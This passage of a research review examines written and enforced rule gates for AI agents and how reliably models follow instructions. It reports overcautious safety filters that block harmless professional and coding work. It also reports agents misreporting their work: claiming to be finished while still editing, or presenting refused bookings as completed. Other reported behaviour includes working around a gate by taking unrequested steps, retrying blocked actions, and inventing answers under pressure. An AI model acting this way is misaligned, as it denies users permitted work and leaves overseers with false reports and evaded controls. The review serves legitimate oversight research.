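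Anthropic has since narrowed the filter by rewriting the list of permitted and forbidden subjects and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. The new classifier still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. A later model, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

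Some adjustments have increased blocking. In June, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that stops one reported jailbreak over 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless coding requests.

Sending blocked requests to another model is better for users than refusing them, but it makes the filter's effect harder to measure. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who overlooked the log would have mistaken the weaker model's answers for Fable 5's.

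## Experiments with yes-or-no rules written into the prompt

Written gates work only if the model follows them, and models vary a good deal in how reliably they follow instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one model followed 85% of direct instructions and another followed all of them.

Most experiments with written rules test limits on what the model writes, such as "do not use this word", because a program can easily check them. Few test a true gate, which makes the next step wait until a condition is met. The experiments on writing limits still show how well different models follow an exact rule, and whether the same rule has the same effect on all of them.

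### How many rules a model can keep at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve rules each, drawn from 36 kinds. A typical task was to write a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" and using no word longer than eight letters. A program checked every rule, so no model's judgement affected the scores.

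The models followed a single rule 71% of the time. With eight rules, they followed any given one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The table shows seven of the models, averaged over prompts of every length. The last column gives the smallest number of rules at which a model followed them all less than half the time.

| Model | Share of rules kept | Answers with every rule kept | Full success falls below 50% at |
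|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.7% | 12.6% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

The other eight models fell below half at two or three rules.

Much of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model keeps each rule with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it keeps all *k* rules with probability *p*^*k*. A model that is 90% reliable on each rule keeps all of seven rules only 48% of the time. Vasileva found that failures within an answer were close to independent. The overall averages don't fit the formula, though, since 0.41^8 is less than 0.1% and the observed rate was 5.7%. This is probably because a few strong models and easy rules account for most of the complete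 successes.

Some of the failures had little to do with forgetting rules. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals, while the Llama models almost never refused. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the lower limit. Since one setting can change the ranking this much, the ranking is weak evidence of which model follows rules best.

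Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference. Giving a model five attempts, or asking it to check and revise its answer, let it handle only one or two more rules. The five attempts produced about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. An output filter that only triggers another attempt may therefore help less than expected. In Nakatsu and Wang's sales experiment, the model fixed all 11 rejected messages, but there the harness gave it feedback on what was wrong.

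### Five thousand keywords or seven rules

Other tests give much higher limits. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Models responded differently as the list grew. The strongest reasoning models stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. Others declined steadily, and some weak models fell sharply early on and levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

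Those scores are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, repeated the test for its May 2026 article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that newer models were perfect at 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because certain combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter.

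GPT-5.5 managed 5,000 rules in one test but failed most of the time with seven in another, partly because of how the tests were scored. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is still missing 50, so it would fail if every rule had to hold. The rest of the difference comes from the kind of rule, because including a given word is one of the easiest demands to combine with others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models mixed rules about words, lengths and openings, and none produced a perfect answer with 80 rules or more.

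Eliav also tested putting the rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message. With 160 rules, this helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. Zhang and colleagues had seen large losses from moving an instruction to the system prompt, but they tested this on Qwen models, and Eliav's result suggests that other models may react differently.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) studied rules that require a model to replace words in a text, and measured how often the model lost the text itself. The odds of this failure rose roughly with the text's length to the power of 3.5, so doubling the length multiplied them by about 11. The number of rules had no effect on them.

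### Rules that need one choice and rules that need a count

Vasileva's results for each type of rule are more useful for designing gates than the overall limit. The table compares how often the models followed a rule when it was the only one in the prompt with how often they followed it across all prompts.

| Rule | Alone | Across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a given word | 98% | 90% |
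| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Never use a given letter | 47% | 51% |

All six rules are binary, since an answer either passes or fails, but that evidently doesn't make a rule easy to keep. The lasting ones can mostly be settled with a single choice, whereas the sentence and paragraph rules require the model to keep a running count while it writes. The ban on a letter is as absolute as the ban on a word, but models broke it half the time even when it was the only rule.

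*Make each rule a yes or no*, a guide for people who write saved instructions, proposes testing whether a reader could mark each rule present or absent without keeping a tally. It recommends taking "under 400 words" out of the saved instructions and asking for the cut afterwards as a separate task. That seems sensible, although the guide presents the test as a way to improve the odds, not a guarantee.

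A second experiment found partly similar results. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models a request for advice along with between 1 and 20 rules from a pool of 22. With one rule, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Compliance held up best for rules about words and fell most for rules about format and length.

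But compliance with "begin with 'Answer:'" was among the fastest to fall, even though the rule is about as simple as a yes-or-no rule can be, because it contradicted other rules in the prompt. Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random without removing contradictory combinations. An answer that begins with "Answer:" cannot also be valid JSON (a strict data format), be entirely lowercase, or sit inside a code block. A prompt with 20 of the 22 rules leaves out only two, so it always contains at least one of these three. Counting only the 15 impossible pairs that the paper lists, a perfect model could follow at most 16 to 18 of the 20 rules, depending on the draw. Claude's 60% is therefore less bad than it looks, though GPT-5-mini's 20% is far too low for contradictions to explain.

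Models also failed at combinations of rules that could be followed together. Claude always followed "exactly five bullets" and "include an Assumptions section" when given either rule alone, but never followed both when given them together. A developer who tests each rule separately would miss this failure. The Assumptions section had to contain at least two items, so perhaps Claude wrote those as bullets too and ended up with more than five.

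A gate such as "if the booking is non-refundable, do not cancel it" needs one decision at one moment, like the ban on a word, so models might still follow it when the prompt contains many other rules. But it also requires the model to look something up and notice that the rule applies, which none of these tests requires. Vasileva tested only rules that all apply at once and left conditional rules to later work.

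### Rewriting the same rules for different models

Anand and Chattaraj then tested whether clearer wording could recover the lost compliance. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of rules as a numbered checklist. It grouped related rules, stated which rule to prefer when two conflicted, and ended each checklist with an instruction to verify every item before finishing. Many practitioners would write a strict prompt similarly.

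On prompts with 8 to 20 rules, the checklist raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compliance fell by 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In a wider test of nine models with 20 rules each, weaker models improved by up to 11.8 points, while some of the strongest got slightly worse. These results fit the first test, though they come from a single run per model. A checklist seems to supply an order that strong models already produce without one.

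The ranking of the models also depended on the task. GPT-5-mini was by far the worst at following 20 rules when it gave advice, but on programming tasks it matched Claude at 44%, ahead of Gemini at 34%. A developer would need to test a written gate on the model and task it is meant for.

### "Always" and "never" in a grid world

One small experiment tested absolute rules about actions. A researcher placed six of the cheaper language models in a simulated grid of 36 squares and told each to reach a green square. The system prompt contained one of three overriding rules: never step on a red tile, never pick up the blue key, or always pick up the yellow ball before opening any door. Each rule had four scenarios, and the researcher ran each scenario ten times per model with the rule and ten times without it.

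Adherence varied widely between models. Adding a rule made the models much less likely to reach the green square, even when a permitted route existed. All six models followed the "always" rule better than the two "never" rules, which might suggest that developers should tell models what to do instead of what to avoid.

The evidence for that is very thin. The test compared one "always" rule with two "never" rules that concerned different objects and needed different skills. Many of the models also couldn't handle objects at all, and a model that never manages to open a door can't break a rule against opening one before picking up the ball. The samples were small too, so a model that kept a rule in ten runs out of ten could still break it in a quarter of all runs.

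Vasileva provides a better comparison, using prompts with rules that contradict each other. When a ban on digits conflicted with a demand for numbers that add up to a given total, the models kept the ban in 91% of cases and never met the demand. When a ban on a letter conflicted with a demand for a word containing that letter, they included the word in 73% of cases and never kept the ban. All 15 models showed this pattern. Since the models favoured the ban in only one of the two conflicts, the choice between "always" and "never" probably matters less than what the rule requires.

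### Telling a model to act on its own doubts

A common kind of written gate tells a model not to answer unless it is confident. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models can use their own confidence in this way. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. If a model's confidence *c* is accurate, it should answer only when

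*c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 10 means answering only when at least 91% sure, and a penalty of 100 raises that threshold to 99%. Besanson uses the same calculation for an agent deciding whether to risk breaking a rule.

The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models hardly changed their behaviour when the researchers varied it from 0.1 to 100. On very hard questions, which they often got wrong, they still answered nearly every time, even when one mistake would cancel out a hundred correct answers. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain had almost no effect.

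The added sentence gives no cut-off, so in this report's terms it is closer to a preference than to a hard gate. "If you are less than 91% sure, do not answer" would be a fairer test of a written gate. Still, the models had access to both the penalty and their own confidence but failed to combine them.

Ordinary code did better with the same information. The researchers took each model's stated confidence, applied the formula outside the model and discarded answers whose confidence was too low. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models compared. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from −0.775 to −0.462.

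However, all ten scores were still below zero, so a program that declined every question would have done better by scoring zero. The external gate applied the threshold correctly, which fixed the models' failure to act on the doubt they reported, but the confidence figures it relied on were much too high. GPT-4.1-mini's reported confidence, for example, averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 points.

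### Forbidding "I don't know"

An independent researcher studied the opposite instruction in two forum posts in 2026. The one tested in the first post told models to choose a letter for every question and never to refuse or claim insufficient information. The post reports 67,221 evaluations of 11 models. Some questions had no answer in the supplied text, some were too ambiguous to answer without clarification, and others asked the model to find an error in a proposed solution.

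The researcher had expected threats to the model's survival to cause the most trouble, and so combined the instruction with either a threat or a harmless message about a quality audit. The table gives the changes in percentage points for eight of the models, each with 873 answers per condition.

| Model | Score without the instruction | Change with harmless message | Change with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
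| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | −26.9 | −16.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.1% | −17.0 | −20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | −15.8 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | 78.6% | −12.8 | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.4% | −12.1 | −19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | −9.3 | −30.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.3% | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | −2.2 | −1.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B also fell sharply with the threat, by 17.8 and 14.9 points, bringing the total to 8 of the 11 models. The two Claude models and the very small Gemma 2 2B showed no significant change.

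The researcher concludes that the instruction is the main cause of the loss and the threat is secondary. That fits Gemini and GPT-5.4, which did worse with the harmless message than with the threatening one. It fits DeepSeek V4 Pro much less well, because adding a threat more than tripled its loss. The direction of the interaction between instruction and threat therefore differs between models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro lost accuracy mainly on the unanswerable questions. It identified all of them without the instruction not to call questions unanswerable, but only 15.7% with that instruction and a threat. Its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

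The models that invented answers were obeying the instruction, which forbade the correct response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored well because it broke an explicit rule from the operator. Most people would prefer that in a medical assistant, but it shows that emphatic wording can't make a written gate binding, since a model may give more weight to another consideration. The instruction did affect the Claude models on the ambiguous questions, where they should have asked for clarification. Sonnet's score fell by about 20 points and Haiku's by 14, although there were only 33 such questions.

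### A threshold in the wording and a threshold in the model

The second post varied the strength of the instruction. Eight models answered questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Zynthoria", and the score was the share of answers in which they declined to invent anything. The average was 87.6% with no special instruction and 90.7% when the models were encouraged to try even if uncertain. It fell to 64.7% when they were told to give direct answers and not to say "I don't know", to 53.7% when they were ordered to always answer and never refuse, and to 51.5% when they were threatened with shutdown.

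The researcher describes this as a binary threshold, which the prompt crosses when it forbids the model to admit ignorance. The results for individual models look quite different from one another:

| Model | No instruction | "Always answer, never refuse" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 95.6% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 34.4% | −32.2 |
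| DeepSeek V3 | 84.4% | 51.1% | −33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 31.1% | −33.3 |
| Mistral Large | 97.8% | 35.6% | −62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3% | 31.1% | −67.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 100.0% | 14.3% | −85.7 |

The average fell by 26 points between the mild and the firm instruction, but that figure doesn't show how individual models changed. All eight could have fallen by 26 points, or three could have fallen by about 70 while five didn't move. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed no threshold, and the average fell another 11 points at the next level, which a single switch would not explain.

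Suppose that a model invents an answer whenever the instruction's influence is stronger than the model's trained tendency to admit ignorance on that question. If that tendency is strong on every question, as Claude's might be, the instruction has no effect. If it is weak on nearly every question, the model invents answers to nearly all of them. If it varies, the model invents answers to only some, as DeepSeek V3 did. The same yes-or-no instruction could therefore produce no change, a partial change or a nearly complete one. This is only an illustration, since the experiment examined only the models' answers and not their internal workings.

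The firm version also changes the wording in three ways at once, adding "must", a request for direct answers and a ban on one phrase. Testing these changes separately would show which one matters.

One person wrote both posts, and the second has obvious weaknesses. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the experiment, and that same model got a perfect score. The main scoring used fixed text patterns, which leaves less room for favouritism, but the scores agreed only moderately with those of a model judge (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Qwen 2.5-72B gave only 70 answers in total, compared with 720 from each of the other models.

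A follow-up on medical, legal and technical questions provides even weaker evidence. Agreement between the two scoring methods was 0.08, barely above chance, and five models scored exactly 57.1%. The identical scores suggest that each model answered very few questions or that the scoring was faulty. The follow-up therefore can't support claims about how models behave in those fields.

Even with these reservations, the gap between 100% and 31% on the same questions is too wide to be noise, but its cause is less certain. The researcher credits Anthropic's training methods. However, OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted almost as well as Claude, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave in on most questions, so knowing who built a model isn't enough to predict how it will respond to the sentence.

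### Demanding a straight answer

Models do sometimes react alike. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) measured how much three small models hedge their answers with words like "perhaps" or "it depends". The experiment used 100 questions, half factual and half matters of opinion. Each model answered each question once with an invitation to add caveats, once with nothing added, and once with the demand "No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the 900 responses from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (constant hedging).

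| Model | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The paper calls Claude the most responsive to commanding language because its score fell furthest between the invitation to add caveats and the demand to drop them. But Claude differed from the other two models mainly in its response to the invitation. Compared with the plain question, the invitation raised the three scores by 0.46, 1.10 (Claude) and 0.73. The demand lowered them by 0.67, 0.63 and 0.55, which is nearly the same for each model.

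The paper treats the demand as a matter of tone, but "no qualifiers" is also an explicit ban, so the experiment can't show whether the models responded to the tone or to the ban. Models can easily leave out qualifiers, which may be why all three complied. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct. In one response, Claude stated flatly that eating meat is unethical, then moved its caveat to after the answer, saying that its own straight answer had been misleading.

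Each model answered each version only once, and GPT-4o-mini scored some of its own answers. A person who rescored 100 responses gave the same score for 67% of them and came within one point for 92%. The scoring is reliable enough to trust the large fall in the average on opinion questions, from 2.38 with the invitation to 0.43 with the demand, but too rough to establish small differences between the three models.

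### A plain instruction and a forced decision

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared two sets of written instructions for reducing flattery. The study covers 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini to prompts that contain false claims, ask for approval of bad behaviour or seek praise. Scores run from 1 (no flattery) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

The simple remedy is an instruction to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises, even if this feels less polite. The complex remedy is much closer to a written gate. Before replying, the model must identify any persona the user has adopted, check the user's claims, and write either "I must challenge this" or "I can agree". The reply must follow that decision.

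With no added instruction, the average flattery score was 2.21. The complex protocol, which made the model take an explicit yes-or-no decision, lowered it to 1.42, and the simple instruction lowered it to 1.16. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the protocol removed about 65% of the measured flattery and the simple instruction about 87%.

One possible reason is that the protocol's decision depends only on whether the user's claims are true, and a user who asks to be told how clever they are may not have made a false claim. The model could write "I can agree" and then flatter the user without breaking the protocol. Requests for praise drew the most flattery of any category. The simple instruction covers such cases better because it mentions politeness directly. The two remedies differ in content as well as structure, so the result doesn't show that forced decisions are a bad idea in general.

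Keough also found that a pass-or-fail verdict misses most of the milder cases. The judge, another Gemini model, gave each response a score and a verdict on whether it had challenged the user. In its verdicts, the judge flagged only 6.4% of the 1,760 responses it had scored as moderately flattering, compared with 96% of the severe ones. A binary output filter built on that verdict would stop most severe flattery but let nearly all moderate flattery through.

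In Shah's tests, too, a plain instruction beat a more complex system on Gemini but not on Claude, so there is little reason yet to expect plain instructions to do better in other model families.

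## Whether a gate changes the model or only what gets through

An enforcement gate can reduce completed violations to zero even if the model attempts them just as often. With written gates, the risk is *surface compliance*, a change in what the model says or shows without a matching change in what it does. A model might tell the airline's customer that it has left the booking alone, but cancel it. It might stop cancelling but compensate the customer in another way that the policy forbids. Or it might note that the fare is non-refundable and still cancel the booking.

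Researchers have observed something like each of these, though often in tests without a gate. In some cases the fault was in the harness, not the model.

### Agents that say the work is finished and keep editing

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had little useful work left to do. They gave five models 60 Java projects (50 standard algorithms and 10 highly graded student assignments). A simulated developer then asked ten times in a row for more refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour), without ever naming a problem to fix. The agents left the code untouched in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

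The researchers searched the reasoning and reply in each turn for phrases suggesting the agent was finished, such as "The code is already well-refactored", then checked whether it had edited anything in that turn. On the student assignments, Claude Opus 4.8 had made edits in 71.7% of the turns with such phrases. On the algorithms, the rate was 24.3% for Opus 4.8, 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16.0% for GPT-5.4, and 4.0% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

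These figures are less certain than they look. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to find turns in which the agent claimed to have stopped, and they put the search's precision at 0.72. They calculated that by counting every flagged turn that contained an edit as a search error, but their main results count the same turns as the agent contradicting itself. The search flagged about 597 turns, about 167 of which contained edits, and we can't tell how many of those were real contradictions.

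Some of these cases may be innocent, since an agent that tidies a method and then writes that no further changes are needed hasn't contradicted itself. The researchers also tuned the search on the algorithms, not on the student assignments, where Opus 4.8's rate was three times as high. That higher rate comes from at most 100 turns (ten assignments with ten turns each).

A measure that ignores what the agents wrote is more reliable. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 stopped editing the code sooner than any other model, at turn 3.24 on average. It started editing again when the requests continued, and its later changes totalled 6.69 times the size of the original code. The figure was 1.44 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.40 for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 usually stopped so late that it had few turns left.

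The user kept asking for changes and no rule told the agents to stop, so this isn't a failed gate. But it suggests that a gate shouldn't rely on what the model says it did. A harness that recorded a turn as "no change" because the agent said so would sometimes be wrong, whereas comparing the files before and after the turn would show whether they had changed.

### Agents that report a conflict and act as if there were none

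In another experiment, the agent's statement was true but had little effect on its actions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects, each with an outdated instruction file, the file of project rules that a coding agent reads at the start of a session. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with the "print" command when all the existing code used a logging tool. Two agents then added a feature to each project.

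Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. In those 79 runs, 86.2% of its choices still followed the outdated file. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs and followed the file in 93.9% of its choices. In 20 runs Codex also changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 cases.

The file was an instruction and the agents followed it, so this isn't disobedience. But a developer who sees an agent report a conflict could easily assume the agent has also resolved it.

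Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code when documentation and code disagree and to list each inconsistency in its reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 7.5% to 94.4% with Claude Code and from 0.8% to 88.3% with Codex, which also stopped rewriting working code. The added sentence is close to a written gate, because it states a condition and what to do when the condition holds. It changed what both agents did, not just what they reported. Claude Code had already noticed nearly every conflict, so it had lacked a rule about which source to follow.

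The sentence may not be good advice in general, because in all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right. If a team had just adopted a new convention and written it into the file, an agent following the sentence would keep using the old one.

### Refused work that looks finished

A gate can make a model's report false. In the text version of the procurement projects, Zhang and colleagues' enforcement gate refused a booking after the model had written its reply, and the model received the refusal only on the next turn. With Qwen3.6-35B on fifteen-step projects, 70 of 86 refused bookings read as completed work because the reply contained a booking line and no sign of a refusal. With Qwen3-235B, 9 of 27 refused bookings did.

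The model had no information about the refusal when it wrote the reply. The researchers therefore changed the harness to report the refusal within the same turn, before the model wrote its visible reply. The number of refused bookings that read as finished in the reply fell to 0 of 89 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0 of 17 for Qwen3-235B, and the success rate hardly changed.

A refusal that the user is never told about may do more damage than an ordinary false block, because the user believes the order has gone out and has no reason to check. The airline gates avoid this problem by returning the refusal as the result of the tool call, before the model answers the customer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent tried to cancel an ineligible booking, received the refusal, and then explained to the customer why none of the four grounds for cancellation applied. The block changed the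 agent's next step as a developer would want.

### When blocked behaviour returns in another form

In the version of the procurement projects with real tools, the standard enforcement gate refused any step that was blocked, finished or cancelled at the moment of the call. When the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B still completed it by carrying out its unfinished prerequisites first. The gate allowed each call because each step was permitted by the time the model called it. But the model broke the prompt's instruction to perform steps only when the user asks for them, since the user had not asked for the prerequisites.

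Over 50 episodes, this produced 15 premature steps and 21 unrequested ones. Zhang and colleagues' stricter gate, which also blocked any step the user had not requested, cut both to zero. Success rose from 88% to 96% with the stricter gate, but the increase could be due to chance.

The same model also did this without a gate. When it had only the written rules, it made 49 premature steps and 13 unrequested ones, which suggests that it was not working around the gate. The standard gate enforced the order of the steps but left out the requirement that the user ask for them. Qwen3-235B made neither mistake behind either gate, so a developer who tested only that model would not have noticed the omission.

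Judging roughly from the airline test, the gate seems to have prevented some mistakes without causing others in their place. With the gate, runs in which Qwen3-235B made changes that the task didn't call for fell from 45 to 21 out of 100. Runs in which it made changes with the wrong details went from 19 to 21.

A gate on tool calls doesn't check what an agent says, so an agent blocked from a harmful action can still give a harmful reply. *LEANGUARD* tests agents against attacks, some of which need only a harmful reply to succeed. In customer service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the gate and 30.2% with it. The gate didn't prevent most of these harmful replies, but there is no sign that it caused more of them. However, the attacks aimed at the reply from the start, so the test can't show what an agent does after a gate blocks its first choice.

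*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) looked for a cruder kind of evasion in small models that tend to repeat failed tool calls. The models could have got around a constraint against exact repeats by reordering the details of the same call, but they wrote different calls instead.

In an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the engineer Stefan Coetzee makes the strongest claim that suppressed behaviour returns, though his evidence is the weakest. He describes several months of trying to stop a Claude model from flattering him. He began with a program that blocked any reply containing a banned phrase, such as "great question", and forced a rewrite. The phrases mostly disappeared from the replies he saw, but he then noticed the model softening its claims and treating him as fragile. After he wrote instructions against that, he caught it accepting a false premise of his without checking it.

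Coetzee calls this symptom substitution, which is plausible because a filter for phrases can't detect an answer that flatters by agreeing. But the post has no record of how often the model did these other things before he banned the phrases. They may have been there all along and become easier to notice once the compliments were gone. His evidence is seven incidents with one user, who also judged them. In one of the first six, a banned kind of phrase got through, although the post says the wording was clean in all six. The model also helped write the post, which LessWrong rejected under a rule against such text.

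Coetzee proposes a controlled study that would settle the question. It would compare a model with no mitigation, one with only the phrase filter, and others with broader instructions, scoring each for deeper kinds of flattery. If the phrase filter alone made those scores worse, that would be evidence of substitution.

### Information that the model has but does not use

In the procurement projects, Qwen3-235B sometimes repeated steps that it had already marked as done in a list Zhang and colleagues told it to keep. This was true of 24 of the 26 repeats they examined in ten-step projects and all 20 in fifteen-step projects.

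In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) studied the same problem inside the model. They showed 16 video-capable models pairs of clips of simulated physical events. One clip in each pair shows how the event ends. In the other, a wall hides the outcome or the clip stops too early, so the right answer is "I don't know". Other pairs kept the same video but changed the question to one that nobody could answer.

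With a plain prompt, the models abstained on at most 49% of the unanswerable items. Yet some of them carried information about which items were unanswerable. The researchers trained a probe on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B using one set of clips and tested it on others. The probe separated answerable from unanswerable clips with a score of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This top score slightly overstates the probe's performance because the researchers used the test labels to choose which layer of the model to read.

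A probe can pick up information that a model never uses. So Pramono and colleagues also altered the activity of a single layer, and could make the model abstain more or less often. This is better evidence that the model uses the signal, but it doesn't prove that the model "knows" an answer is missing, because the alteration might just make the words "I don't know" more likely.

A second version of the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, which is close to a written gate. All 16 models then abstained more often on unanswerable items. The table shows five of them, along with the share of answerable items on which each wrongly abstained.

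| Model | Abstained when it should, plain prompt | With the instruction | Abstained wrongly, plain prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

The instruction worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, with a large rise in correct abstentions and few wrongful ones. Gemma 4 E4B abstained more often overall, including on a quarter of the questions it could have answered. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the impressive probe, correct abstentions rose by 11 points and wrongful abstentions by nearly 8. Although that model contained the relevant information, the instruction was evidently not enough to make it use that information.

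More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On one set of unanswerable questions, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering abstained 71.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the version that doesn't. In about a quarter of the reasoning version's invented answers that the researchers examined, the reasoning included a doubt that the final answer left out.

In the confidence experiment in the previous section, instructions barely changed the models' behaviour, and ordinary code had to act on the uncertainty they reported. In the video experiment, a one-sentence instruction was often enough to change behaviour. This might be because the video instruction named the action to take, whereas the confidence instruction left the model to work out a threshold from a penalty. That is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

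### How often models try again

Fatmi, who is building a gate product called Faramesh, claims in *Models Self-Censor When Policy Gates Exist* that a model behind a hard gate soon stops proposing actions that the gate would block. His main example is a customer support agent that, within hours of a rule against refunds above 500, stopped suggesting them. The article gives no counts, names no company and describes no comparison.

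Within one conversation, the claim is reasonable, because the model reads the refusal and may well try something else. For an agent to stop offering large refunds to new customers, though, the refusals would have to carry over into later conversations through something like a shared memory, a changed prompt or further training. Fatmi says the effect doesn't come from training or prompts, which leaves no obvious mechanism.

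In the airline test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-235B attempted a forbidden change in 24 of 100 runs both with and without the gate. Qwen3.6-35B did so in 10 of 200 runs with the gate and 7 of 200 without it. We should expect similar rates, because a gate that sends a message only when it refuses something can't influence the first attempt.

*DeLoop* (2026) reports a similar result for repeated tool calls. A blocker refused any call that duplicated an earlier one and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B proposed a duplicate in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. The blocker may have been too weak to change the agent's behaviour, since the agent still received the result it requested. The paper's own method, which uses the agent's repeated actions as a learning signal, cut the rate to 13.6%.

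After a refusal, models differ in how soon they give up. *LEANGUARD* counts blocked calls and the distinct actions behind them for five Qwen models on customer service tasks. In one condition the gate said only that the call had not run, and in the other it also gave the rule and a hint. Dividing calls by actions gives the average number of attempts at each blocked action:

| Model | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
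|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.92 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.81 | 1.26 |

Giving a reason for the block reduced repetition in every model except the smallest. Without a reason, agents across all five models made 983 blocked calls for 620 actions, so they tried at least 41% of those actions only once. With a reason, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions and tried at least 63% only once. Models therefore often give up on a blocked action, as Fatmi says, but many try again. The agents rarely recovered from a block, later meeting the missing requirement and completing the action in only 5.5% of cases without a reason and 9.1% with one.

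In other tests, models persisted more after a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' tool version of the procurement projects, the standard gate refused calls from Qwen3.6-35B on 29 turns, and the model tried again on 22 of them. With the stricter gate, it tried again on 14 of 15. At one level of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payments by agents, the policy denies every transfer. Models made 9,385 denied calls in 4,960 evaluations at that level, an average of nearly two per evaluation.

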